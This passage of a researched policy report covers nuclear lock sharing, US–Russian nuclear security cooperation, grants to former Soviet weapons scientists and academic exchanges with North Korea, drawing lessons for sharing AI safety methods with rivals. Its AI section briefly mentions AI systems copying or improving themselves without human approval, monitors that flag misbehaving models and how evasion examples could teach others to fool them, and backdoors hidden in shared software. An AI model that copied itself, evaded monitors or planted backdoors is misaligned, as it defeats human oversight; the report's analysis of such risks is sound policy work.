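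Agnew, who had gone on to direct Los Alamos, thought the refusal foolish. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this", he told the Times, and named Iran among the countries that might need it. In *No PALs For Paks*, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2007) mentions a friend's 1999 article that took a middle course, arguing that the coup in Pakistan that year showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. Declassifying it would have repeated what McNaughton did in 1962.

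### How well the theory fits

Ding's theory explains why the same government could talk freely about locks in 1962 and refuse to share them in the 1990s. But the law had also changed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, so it could not have stopped McNaughton. Its ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and it covers Pakistan because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty does recognise China as one, so the ban does not explain the Clinton administration's refusal to share locks with China. The main reason for that refusal seems to have been the fear of giving away too much, as Ding would expect.

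American dealings with France show that officials could find a way around legal obstacles when they wanted to. From the early 1970s, American scientists listened to French colleagues describe their warhead designs and told them whether they were on the right track. They called this "negative guidance" or "20 questions". The Americans did not have to describe their own weapons, but their answers steered the French away from mistakes and helped them build better warheads. Washington could accept that from an ally, but the same method would have defeated the purpose with a rival, whose warheads it did not want to improve.

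Pakistan's fear of a kill switch shows that the recipient also has to trust the device, which a theory about the donor's risks can easily miss. Sharing an idea is safer for both sides than supplying a device, because the recipient's own engineers build the lock and know what is in it.

### Two laboratory directors go to Sarov

Scientists went furthest with such exchanges in Russia in the 1990s. According to Hecker (2017), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, the Soviet collapse left behind tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than a million kilograms of fissile material (the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used to make bombs) and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers. Soviet security had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the secret police, and the state that supplied them had just broken up.

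In February 1992, Washington and Moscow approved exchange visits by the directors of their weapons design laboratories. Stanford FSI's *Nuclear cooperation essential*, by Hecker, describes how Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, who ran the Russian institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk, visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, went to the two Russian cities, which had been secret until shortly before. Some scientists from the two sides had already met during the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

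The laboratories began with basic science, including experiments that used explosives to produce very strong magnetic fields. Russian physicists were as good at this as anyone, so they could take part as equals while their institutes were running out of money. The trust built through these experiments helped when the scientists moved on to securing nuclear material. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, later said that both sides had to benefit, because a programme that helped only one would have aroused suspicion.

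Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, including PALs, joined Los Alamos and Livermore. A government agreement of December 1994 allowed the laboratories to exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads. Federal scientists told Sanger and Broad that both countries declassified some warhead information to speed this up. Neither government seems likely to have done so for people it had never met, which is good evidence for Ding's point about trust. It is weaker evidence that trust was sufficient, because Russia in the mid-1990s was also poor, friendly to Washington and no longer planning for a war with it.

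### Fences, seals and inventories

Most of the money went to protecting nuclear material outside weapons. American and Russian teams worked on fences, metal doors and cameras to keep intruders out, badges to limit who could enter a store, and seals to show whether anyone had opened a container. They also worked on measuring instruments and computer databases so that managers knew how much material each building held.

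The inventories were most useful against thieves who worked at the site. In 1992 an employee of a plant at Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to pass for the ordinary losses that the plant's records allowed for. More precise measurements might have stopped this employee, although a fence would not have.

The laboratories' programme started small, spending $14 million in fiscal years 1994 and 1995, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1996 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. By then it had improved controls at two research reactors and had begun to supply monitors to several Russian defence facilities. In 1996 the United States extended its help to all known sites with weapons-usable nuclear material outside weapons.

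Progress after that was slow relative to the spending. The Department of Energy counted 332 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states that needed security systems, and by February 2000 it had equipped 113 of them, about a third. GAO noted that most of the 113 held only small amounts of weapons-usable material. According to GAO, the department was improving security for 192 tonnes of material in Russia a year later, but Russian officials were delaying work on several hundred tonnes more because they feared revealing secrets.

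Official totals need careful reading because, as GAO pointed out in 2007, the department called a building "secured" once it had received limited upgrades, even when more were due. Russia still refused access to two sites that held vast amounts of material. By then the departments of Energy and Defense reported improvements at 62 Russian warhead sites and planned to help with 35 more by the end of 2008.

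In *Striking a Balance*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge blames officials for the loss of momentum. She argues that cooperation worked best when officials set goals, found money and coordinated the work, while scientists built trust, drew up technical plans and oversaw them on site. She thinks the balance shifted too far towards the bureaucracy from the late 1990s. Access to the most sensitive sites would have been difficult in any case, because they came last and Russia had most to hide there.

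### How the partnerships ended

The agreement that gave the American programme its legal basis expired in June 2013, and work continued under a different one. The United States had been gradually handing responsibility to Russia and expected to keep helping until January 2018. But in December 2014, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and Washington had imposed sanctions, Russia announced that it was ending nearly all nuclear security cooperation.

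GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes how much of their work the American teams had finished. The United States had spent more than $1 billion over two decades, and in its last years the programme covered 25 Russian sites. Teams estimated that they had finished 90 percent of their projects at one site, but other sites were further behind, and the records were too incomplete for GAO to give an overall figure. One site still lacked several kilometres of modern fence, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia ended cooperation before signing contracts for $300,000 of alarm software and a $1 million guard building that would have shortened the guards' response time.

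Since fiscal year 2015, Congress has largely barred the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that ran the programme, from paying for new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so by the time of GAO's report. A few technical exchanges continued because the agency classed them as a mutual exchange of ideas rather than assistance.

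Russia held at least 617,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kilograms of plutonium, according to a 2013 estimate that GAO cites. A bomb may need as little as 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At those amounts, the stockpile would be enough for nearly 40,000 bombs, though not all of the uranium is weapon-grade. American officials can no longer visit the sites, so they know little about how well Russia guards the material.

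### Did Russian practice change?

The scientists who took part have no doubt that the effort was worthwhile. Hecker edited a book about it, *Doomed to Cooperate*, with contributions from dozens of Russian and American participants. A review in Physics Today, also titled *Doomed to Cooperate*, called the book, "to overstate only slightly", a true story of scientists and engineers working together to save the world. In *Epilogue*, the book's closing chapter, Hecker (2023) writes that nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon, there was no serious nuclear accident, and Russia lost very little nuclear material and only a limited amount of know-how.

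That is a remarkable record, but it does not establish how much the partnerships contributed. The Russian economy recovered after 2000, and the state could again pay its guards and scientists. The security services also tightened their control over the closed cities. An expert GAO interviewed thought this might have reduced the near-term risk of insider theft.

GAO's figures on maintenance are more useful because they show what Russian staff did with the equipment. American teams rated each site on seven points, such as training, repairs and whether staff tested their own systems. Between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last round, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. Many sites still had low scores, though, and the American raters had an interest in showing progress.

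Twenty years of close contact seems to have changed Russia's nuclear equipment and some of its regulations more than its managers' priorities. The civilian nuclear regulator kept improving its rules after 2014, with American technical support on 11 regulations, though nobody outside Russia knows how well the sites comply. The programme also taught Russian managers to take theft by employees more seriously. But experts told GAO that managers still preferred to spend money on keeping outsiders out, and would probably neglect the insider threat unless the government required them to address it. The government had no such requirement when cooperation ended.

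### From warheads to AI models

RAND draws two lessons for AI from the PAL story. The United States may again find it in its own interest to keep a competitor safer, and a record of contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But help with safety might also advance Chinese AI, so RAND thinks it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues are more open to sharing techniques. They suggest that a state could pass on a method that reliably stopped AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, if doing so revealed nothing sensitive.

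The nearest equivalent to a PAL is probably a control on who can copy or run a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A developer might require two people to approve any copying of the weights. An engineer can explain that rule in a sentence without revealing anything about the model. An incident-reporting form is as easy to describe, and so is a rule that models must be tested for dangerous abilities before release.

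A monitor is an intermediate case. It is a model that reads what another model is doing and alerts a person when something looks wrong. A competent laboratory could build a version from a short description, but making it work well requires examples of real attempts to get past it, and a developer who shared those would be telling outsiders how to evade its own monitor. Similarly, McNaughton could describe a coded switch to the public, but how engineers hid it inside a warhead remained secret.

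Other methods require a model's weights, or help from someone who has them. These include interpretability research, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to the computations inside it, and tests that retrain a model to see whether dangerous abilities return. Outsiders can run simpler tests by questioning a model through its ordinary interface, but the answers reveal how capable it is. Bucknall and colleagues add that tests for knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may themselves contain sensitive information.

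An AI method can also be easy to explain but risky to share. In training on human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. The procedure has been in print for years. But a rival who adopted it would also get a more useful model, whereas a lock on a warhead does not increase its yield. Before sharing an AI method, a developer would have to consider how much the explanation reveals about its own model and how much the method would improve the other side's.

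The analogy is weaker still because so much AI safety research is already published. In 1962 an official could tell Moscow something new in a speech, but a Chinese laboratory can already read most of the basic ideas in AI safety. It may lack the practical skill to apply them, which Ding argues a rival will be slowest to share. On the other hand, some Chinese companies publish their models' weights, whereas no government publishes its warhead designs. American researchers can study the insides of those models without asking anyone in China for access.

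Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed software, a concern much like Pakistan's suspicion of American locks. A laboratory could avoid this risk by taking only a written specification and writing its own code, but the donor could not then know whether the laboratory had used the specification. Even if it had, a method that worked on one model might fail on the next.

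RAND's two lessons are also in tension. RAND wants experts to build relationships now, but on subjects well away from the technology. The American and Russian laboratories, by contrast, built theirs through difficult physics that both sides enjoyed, and turned to locks and inventories afterwards. Officials comparing incident forms may also get to know each other, but they are unlikely to be the people who would later have to explain a complicated safety method to a rival.

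## Grants and training for former Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried about its weapons scientists as well as its warheads. Physical security couldn't stop physicists and microbiologists from taking their knowledge abroad, and many had lost some or all of their pay. The United States and its allies offered to pay them for civilian research. Two researchers later asked Russian scientists, some with Western grants and some without, whether they would consider working in states such as Iran and North Korea. Few other exchanges with a restricted jurisdiction have produced such data on individuals.

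### The Moscow centre

US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in the Kremlin on 17 February 1992, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The European Communities, the United States, Japan and Russia signed the founding agreement that November. CORDIS's *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre* explains that a protocol let them apply the agreement provisionally from March 1994 while they waited for the Russian parliament to ratify it. The agreement, reprinted in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), also lists wider aims, including bringing the scientists into the international scientific community. A sister centre in Kiev began funding projects in 1995.

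GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), the fullest account of the money, reports that funders had put $283 million into projects at the Moscow centre by March 2001. About $127 million came from the United States, $98 million from the European Union and $36 million from Japan. By mid-2010 the total had passed $835 million (ISTC 2010).

The centre paid scientists directly into their own bank accounts. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. The scientists worked on projects such as cancer drugs, reactor safety and environmental clean-up. The grants also covered equipment and travel to international conferences, where scientists presented their results and met Western colleagues. Later the two centres added some business training and help with patents.

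American-funded projects employed 114 senior weapons scientists in 1994 and 6,824 in 1999. Counting all funders, the two centres had paid about 21,000 by early 2001. Nobody knew what share of all senior weapons scientists this was, because estimates of their number in 1991 ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. ISTC now advertises more than 80,000 grants to scientists. That exceeds the highest estimate, so it must include many junior staff or repeat grants.

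### How officials chose and checked projects

Scientists first submitted proposals to their own governments, which had to approve them and certify the weapons experience of the people named in them. American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the two centres. They checked whether an institute was working with Iran in sensitive fields, asked outside scientists about the quality of the research, and generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. In a separate review, officials looked for dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications. They rejected a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, for example, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Lack of money excluded more proposals than the American criteria did. Of 148 proposals reviewed for a board meeting in March 2001, 92 met the criteria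 and the State Department funded 31.

Once a project began, the centre's staff spent at least one day at the institute, interviewed scientists in confidence, and compared timesheets with financial reports. American defence auditors did another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and took technical experts along on 44 of them. Most of the problems they found were minor. Some scientists had charged for the days in the budget instead of the days they had worked, and one in Ukraine had claimed pay while in hospital and had to return it. When some scientists at one Russian institute couldn't show that they had done the work, the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute had dealt with the problem.

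GAO found that three-quarters of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and nearly half for 50 or fewer. The agreements did not forbid them to continue weapons research for their institutes. Auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time, and had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The audits were good evidence that the civilian research took place, but they could not show that it had replaced weapons research.

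### What scientists said they would do

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether the grants changed what scientists were willing to do. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) draws on a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists from 2002 and 2003, which Ball also described in a lecture summarised in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. The respondents worked at 20 institutes in fields that could be relevant to weapons. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the scientists who designed nuclear warheads. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied.

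In answer to the central question, about a fifth of the scientists said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among the others. With half the sample in each group, these figures imply an overall share of 18.5 percent, slightly below the 21 percent that Ball reported, perhaps because some people skipped questions. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while experience of weapons research made no difference.

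In the same survey, 61 percent of respondents agreed that Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper by Gerber and Ball on the same respondents, found that a sense of social responsibility was common but weaker among younger scientists.

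Ball concluded that "the programs work". A gap of 13 points between two groups of about 300 people is unlikely to be chance, but the grants were not awarded at random, and the scientists who won them may have differed from the rest beforehand. For example, scientists who already had friends in Western laboratories may have been both more likely to win a grant and less likely to consider North Korea. The survey would then show a gap even if the grants had changed nobody's mind. Age could have a similar effect, since the ISTC favoured senior scientists and older people were less willing to go anyway. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for unrecorded opinions that people held before they applied.

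Two comparisons could narrow the problem. Scientists whom Western funders refused resemble the winners more than people who never applied do, because they at least wanted a grant. But Ball's figure of 25 percent combines the two groups, and only about 72 people had been refused. If a quarter of them were willing to go, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. Russian grants offer a better comparison. Ball and Gerber found that winning one did not reduce willingness to work in these countries. If the gap merely reflected the kind of scientist who wins grants, winners of Russian grants should also have been less willing to go. This makes an effect of Western contact more plausible, although Russian grants may have been smaller, and winners of Western grants may already have been more drawn to the West.

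The answers also need some caution. Considering a job does not mean taking it. The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme, and scientists who hoped for another grant had a reason to give a reassuring answer. The question was also about moving abroad, whereas Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing risk that foreigners would come to Russia to learn. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds. Even a real fall from 25 to 12 percent would leave many people willing to go. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had warned in 1996 that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to Moscow, could do the damage.

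A different grant programme allowed a fairer test. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to over 26,000 Soviet-trained scientists who had published at least three papers since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists just above that cut-off with those just below it, who were probably much alike in other ways. The grant more than doubled their publications and kept people in science. Its effect on emigration was less clear. It seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow, and a second grant, for the research teams of top scientists, seems to have made leaving easier. These were basic researchers, and most of the emigrants went to the West, Israel or other parts of Europe, so the study offers little evidence about moves to Iran or North Korea. It does show that money can change what scientists do with their careers, and that funders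 can't assume a grant will keep them at home.

### Inside the bioweapons institutes

The biological programme ran into harder problems, because vaccine and weapons research use much of the same equipment and many of the same skills. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. Many of its laboratories belonged to Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug company. According to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), the Soviet programme employed 60,000 people at about 50 institutes by the late 1980s. Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and Russia halted a separate arrangement for British and American visits in 1994.

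Grants gave foreigners access to these institutes where inspections had failed. Between 1994 and 1999 the United States spent about $20 million on research with them, through the ISTC and a separate Energy Department programme. It paid more than 2,200 people, about 745 of them senior weapons scientists, and gained some access to over 30 institutes, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department considered most important. GAO's staff toured six in December 1999 and took photographs. They found that scientists earned $40 to $80 a month and that the budget at Obolensk, a leading centre for work on bacteria, had fallen from $25 million to $2.5 million in eight years. The Defense Department told Congress that the visits had given it "high confidence" that institutes such as Obolensk were no longer doing offensive work.

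Scientists in this position had been tempted to work for other countries. Igor Domaradskij, who had helped to run Obolensk, wrote in a memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Officials at three of the six institutes told GAO that countries of concern had approached them about questionable research. They said they had refused because they had pledged to avoid such work, which the United States required before it would fund them. This is the most direct testimony that the programme changed a decision, but the officials depended on American money and were speaking to American auditors. State and Defense officials said they had evidence of similar effects at 15 or more institutes, but it was classified.

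At least four military institutes stayed closed to outsiders. Their scientists never applied to the ISTC, and the pledge covered only institutes that took American money. GAO pointed out that American support for the open institutes might free Russian funds for the closed ones, and that nothing could stop scientists who kept up their skills on civilian grants from later using them at a military laboratory.

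State and Defense officials largely accepted the critics' main objection, that long-term support could preserve the ability to make biological weapons. A former deputy chief of Biopreparat, by then living in Virginia, thought its leaders tolerated foreign grants because the money kept their institutes intact. The risk grew when Washington proposed joint research on dangerous pathogens, including smallpox. The Defense Department said it would fund the most sensitive projects only if an American scientist worked in the same laboratory, at about $250,000 a year. Russia had not agreed to that by the time of GAO's report. The three departments involved defended the programme by arguing that leaving the institutes to poorer and less scrupulous customers would be worse.

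Later evidence strengthened the objection. In 2007 GAO examined the Energy Department's programme, which also employed nuclear and chemical weapons scientists. The programme was meant to occupy ageing Soviet experts, but officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes said it helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, as FEDweek reported. More than half of the roughly 6,500 participants in a sample of 97 projects claimed no weapons experience, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). The department disputed GAO's conclusion that the programme needed reassessment. The Moscow Times (2011) cited the recruitment finding in an article on Russia's departure from the ISTC, but the finding did not concern the ISTC, which had stricter rules on who could take part.

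### Why the grants had a hold, and how it ended

Steady pay was probably the main reason scientists stayed in the programme. The money went to them personally, so a director could not divert it, and it stopped when the project ended. That gave the American pledge some force. But pay may not be the whole explanation, because Russian grants had no apparent effect on scientists' willingness to go abroad, though those grants may have been too small to matter.

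Besides the money, contact with foreign colleagues is the most likely influence on the scientists. Every American-funded ISTC project had a Western partner, who might visit the institute, host its scientists or do part of the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reported that American participants thought these relationships could play a powerful role in keeping weapons skills from spreading. Conferences and publications let scientists build a reputation abroad that they could lose by working for North Korea. No study separated the effects of these influences from those of the money. The audits probably did less to change attitudes, but they gave Congress a reason to keep paying.

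This combination depended on Russian poverty. Large Chinese AI companies already pay their researchers well, so a foreign funder could offer those researchers colleagues and recognition but would have little financial leverage over them. On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC without giving a reason. According to Schweitzer (2012), Russian officials had been saying for four years that the work of moving weapons scientists into civilian jobs was complete. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds that they had long complained about the centre's tax-free status, and that the security agencies feared espionage. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the ISTC moved to Kazakhstan, so Western staff and auditors lost the access to Russian laboratories that the project agreements had given them.

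## Computer science teaching and joint research with North Korea

Unlike Russian scientists, who could deal directly with their foreign funders, North Korean scientists usually have a government official with them when they meet foreigners, and few can write to a foreign colleague afterwards. Even so, an American university and a university in Pyongyang wrote software together for most of the 2000s.

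### A library for Kim Chaek University

In 2001 Stuart Thorson and Thomas Harblin of Syracuse University asked the Korea Society, a New York non-profit, whether they could work on information technology with a North Korean university. Neither was an expert on Korea. Donald Gregg, the society's president and a former ambassador to South Korea, took them to North Korea's mission to the United Nations, the country's only official presence in the United States. The mission suggested Kim Chaek University of Technology, the leading technical university in Pyongyang. The Syracuse team describes these events in a chapter of *U.S.-DPRK Educational Exchanges*, edited by Shin and Lee (2011).

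Kim Chaek University of Technology and Syracuse University began exchange visits in March 2002. By the end of 2005 they had held eight, each lasting one to five weeks, according to *Summary Status Report KUT/SU Research Collaboration* (2005), by the two universities and The Korea Society. Five took place in Syracuse, two in Pyongyang and one in Beijing. Both universities kept sending the same people, so each visit could build on the previous one.

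The teams discussed machine translation and worked on proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. Their main project was software for a digital library. Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly advised Kim Chaek to build one in September 2001, so the project had his support. It also suited American law because the teams adapted open-source software, which anyone could download. Under the deemed export rules, even talking to the visitors about many technical subjects could require a licence unless the material was already public.

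The North Koreans first planned to catalogue the library with their own coding system and software. They switched to Dublin Core, an international standard that describes documents by fields such as title, creator and date. This is unusually clear evidence that the exchange influenced them, because the Syracuse team knew their original plan.

### Licences, visas and two telephone lines

In November 2005 the heads of the two universities signed an application to export a few basic computers to Kim Chaek, for a laboratory that would match one in Syracuse. The US Commerce Department refused on foreign policy grounds, at a low point in the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The Syracuse team complained that much of the controlled equipment was on sale all over China and already in use at North Korean universities. In 2007 Syracuse sent desks, chairs, tables and filing cabinets,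 which it could export without a licence.

The refusal may also have hurt Syracuse's plan to host young North Korean lecturers. The university had raised money to bring five or six over each year, but none came. Seo and Thorson (2010), in *Academic Science Engagement with North Korea*, suggest that some officials in Pyongyang saw the missing computers as a broken promise. They also suspect that nobody senior enough had approved stays of several months. Syracuse then asked an American diplomat to tell the North Koreans that Washington valued such exchanges, and this request may have tied the plan to the nuclear talks. After investigators blamed North Korea in May 2010 for sinking a South Korean warship, the United States temporarily stopped issuing visas to North Korean educational delegations.

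The research teams could hardly correspond between visits. A member of the North Korean group said that fewer than ten people in the country had unrestricted internet access. The mission in New York had two telephone lines to Pyongyang, one mainly for faxes, and its diplomats relayed messages between the teams.

The library opened in January 2006. Officials later told the Syracuse team that new digital libraries at two other universities followed its design. The Yongbyon nuclear complex also acquired a digital library, though it may have followed a different model. Kim Chaek also began developing a distance-learning system in 2006, which carried lectures to factory colleges and research institutes over the national intranet, according to 38 North's *Building a State-Controlled Knowledge Infrastructure* (2026). Dublin Core was meant to let libraries share their records across borders, but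 North Korean students used a network cut off from the global internet, so the state got a better library without opening it to the world.

The partners also ran summer courses in technical English in Beijing, where about 20 North Koreans a year had unlimited internet access at their hotel. One participant later ran the education ministry's information technology department and asked the Americans how North Korea could enter an international programming contest for students. Three teams took part in 2006 and won medals. In 2007 the Kim Chaek team qualified for the world finals in Canada, but the North Korean government did not send it and gave no reason.

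### A university with foreign teachers

Pyongyang University of Science and Technology (PUST) reached more students. James Kim, a Korean American evangelical Christian, had already founded a university in north-eastern China, and PUST says North Korea asked for a similar one in 2001. It opened in October 2010 and grew to about 500 undergraduates and 60 graduate students. Foreign volunteers taught in English, mainly electronic and computer engineering, finance and management, and agriculture and life sciences. In 2017 the university awarded 100 bachelor's and 20 master's degrees, according to PUST's *Pyongyang University of Science and Technology completes another year* (2017). Most of the graduates were due to continue studying at state universities or take jobs in research institutes and administration, including banking.

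That spring North Korea arrested two Korean American staff members and held them until May 2018. In June 2017 an American student died after more than a year in North Korean detention, and from 1 September the US government banned Americans from travelling to the country. About 60 of PUST's roughly 130 foreigners, counting families, had been American. The university began its autumn term with half its teachers, according to The Express Tribune's *Pyongyang university needs non-US teachers as travel ban leaves staff shortages* (2017).

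The ban now runs until 31 August 2027. La Nación's *Es oficial* lists the main exceptions as journalists, Red Cross staff, people with compelling humanitarian reasons and others whose trips serve the national interest. A computer science lecturer would probably have to rely on the national interest exception. Some Americans used to enter on a second passport, but North Korea now bars US dual nationals, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea bans US dual nationals from entering country* (2026).

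The remaining foreign teachers left in early 2020, when North Korea closed its borders because of Covid-19, and taught online for four years. Some returned in August 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Some foreign professors at North Korea's private international university return to Pyongyang*.

### Seismometers on a volcano

Geologists had an easier time working with North Korea. In 946, Mount Paektu, a volcano on the Chinese border, produced one of the largest eruptions of the past few thousand years. A series of small earthquakes there between 2002 and 2005 worried North Korean scientists, who invited British volcanologists to visit. The British first came in 2011, and in 2013 the joint team installed six seismometers, which revealed partly molten rock in the crust below the mountain. The team published the result in *Science Advances* in 2016, with a North Korean, Ri Kyong-Song,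 as first author.

The North Koreans had asked for help with a danger to their own people, and the British gained access to a side of the volcano that few foreigners had studied. This was clearly safety research. Unlike monitoring a volcano, though, following most AI safety norms requires developers or states to give something up.

### What Resolution 2321 suspends

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2321 (2016)* in response to North Korea's nuclear test of September 2016. Paragraph 11 requires all UN members to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with persons or groups that North Korea officially sponsors or that represent it. Since the state runs nearly every North Korean university and institute, the suspension covers almost any researcher a foreigner is likely to meet. The paragraph makes exceptions that depend on the field.

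| Field | What paragraph 11 requires |
|---|---|
| Medical exchanges | Nothing, as the suspension does not apply |
| Nuclear science and technology; aerospace and aeronautical engineering; advanced manufacturing techniques | The Security Council's sanctions committee must decide, case by case, that the activity will not contribute to North Korea's sensitive nuclear work or missile programmes |
| All other fields | The foreign partner's own government must reach that conclusion and notify the committee in advance |

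The committee works by consensus, so a single member can block a project in the second group. Nobody has to approve the notice for a project in the third group, but a university cannot send it without persuading its government to vouch for the work. Volcanology and most computer science belong in the third group. The Syracuse library would have needed only a notice. A project on controlling industrial robots might need the committee's approval, because it could count as advanced manufacturing.

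Teaching comes under a separate rule. A European legal text reproduced by Better Regulation requires governments to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in subjects that would contribute to nuclear weapons or their delivery systems. The subjects include "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences" and advanced electrical engineering. The rule applies to teaching by a country's nationals as well as on its territory, so it also covers a European lecturer in Pyongyang. An introductory programming course is probably allowed, but the limit is unclear, and a cautious university may decide not to teach one. American sanctions law separately restricts papers and teaching.

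### Enforcement after the UN panel

Resolution 2321 still binds every UN member, and the sanctions committee still exists. But the panel of experts that investigated violations closed in April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to replace it. The team relies on open sources and its members' own information, according to its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). China and Russia are not members, and North Korea calls the team's work illegal.

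China and Russia are also expanding their academic ties with Pyongyang. In November 2025, Kim Chaek held a conference for the heads of research institutes from China, Russia and elsewhere, which The Korea Times (2025) described as a possible violation of sanctions. If the work discussed fell outside the sensitive fields, whether the conference violated sanctions depends on whether the visitors' governments had notified the sanctions committee. In September 2026, Russia and North Korea agreed to recognise each other's degrees (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea, Russia ink deal to recognize university degrees*). Novosibirsk State University's *NSU and Kim Il Sung University to Cooperate* announces student internships of one to three months and joint research in fields including information technology.

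In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, eleven governments accuse Russia of using student visas to disguise North Korean labourers, so some student exchange may not involve study. No neutral body is responsible for checking this now that the UN panel is gone.

### North Korean AI research and its co-authors

The best count of North Korean AI papers is in Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024). Kim searched a database of international journals and conferences for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. China ranked first, with about 860,000. The search terms included general statistical methods, so some of the 161 papers are not really about AI. But the database leaves out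 North Korea's own journals, where much of its work appears.

The North Korean authors had partners in at least 12 countries. Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 papers, and several of the most active were universities near the border. Kim found one AI paper with an author at an American university and one with an author at a university in South Korea. The first, from 2017, used a neural network to control a motor for industrial robots. It may have been lawful, because its authors had published related work under the same Chinese grants before the resolution existed. In the second, from 2019, two researchers at PUST and one at George Mason University's campus in Incheon compared ways for a computer to read printed Chinese characters. Kim found no sign that any of the foreign partnerships had a direct military purpose, but warned that know-how from them could be diverted to military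 use.

More recent information comes mostly from state media, which have an interest in making the work sound impressive. In November 2026 the *Pyongyang Times* named the country's ten best information technology organisations. *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (Lee, 2026) reports that an institute at Kim Il Sung University had won a national AI contest with generative AI for education, and that one at Kim Chaek had built AI software and a digital network linking county hospitals. These achievements do not suggest that either institute has built a frontier model.

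### Does teaching programming help hackers?

North Korean computing matters to the outside world far more because of theft than because of teaching or joint research. Hackers working for the state stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the monitoring team's figures in WorldECR (2025). One raid on the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.4 billion of the 2025 figure. The United States later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion, as reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). North Korea has also sent thousands of IT workers to at least eight countries. Many pose as foreigners to get remote jobs and send their pay home.

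Critics say that foreign teachers help to train North Korean hackers. Kim Chaek has produced some of them. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, who had studied there, over the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. The charges did not connect Park with the Syracuse project. Still, anyone the university admitted could use the digital library, and Syracuse had no control over what Kim Chaek's graduates did.

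Defenders reply that the state trains its own programmers anyway, and the evidence mostly supports them. Kim Chaek was writing its own library software before Syracuse offered a replacement. Its students did well in an international contest the first time they entered, after about three weeks of preparation in Beijing. If PUST's three main departments were of similar size, it would have produced about 33 computing and electronics graduates in 2017, a small number compared with a workforce of thousands.

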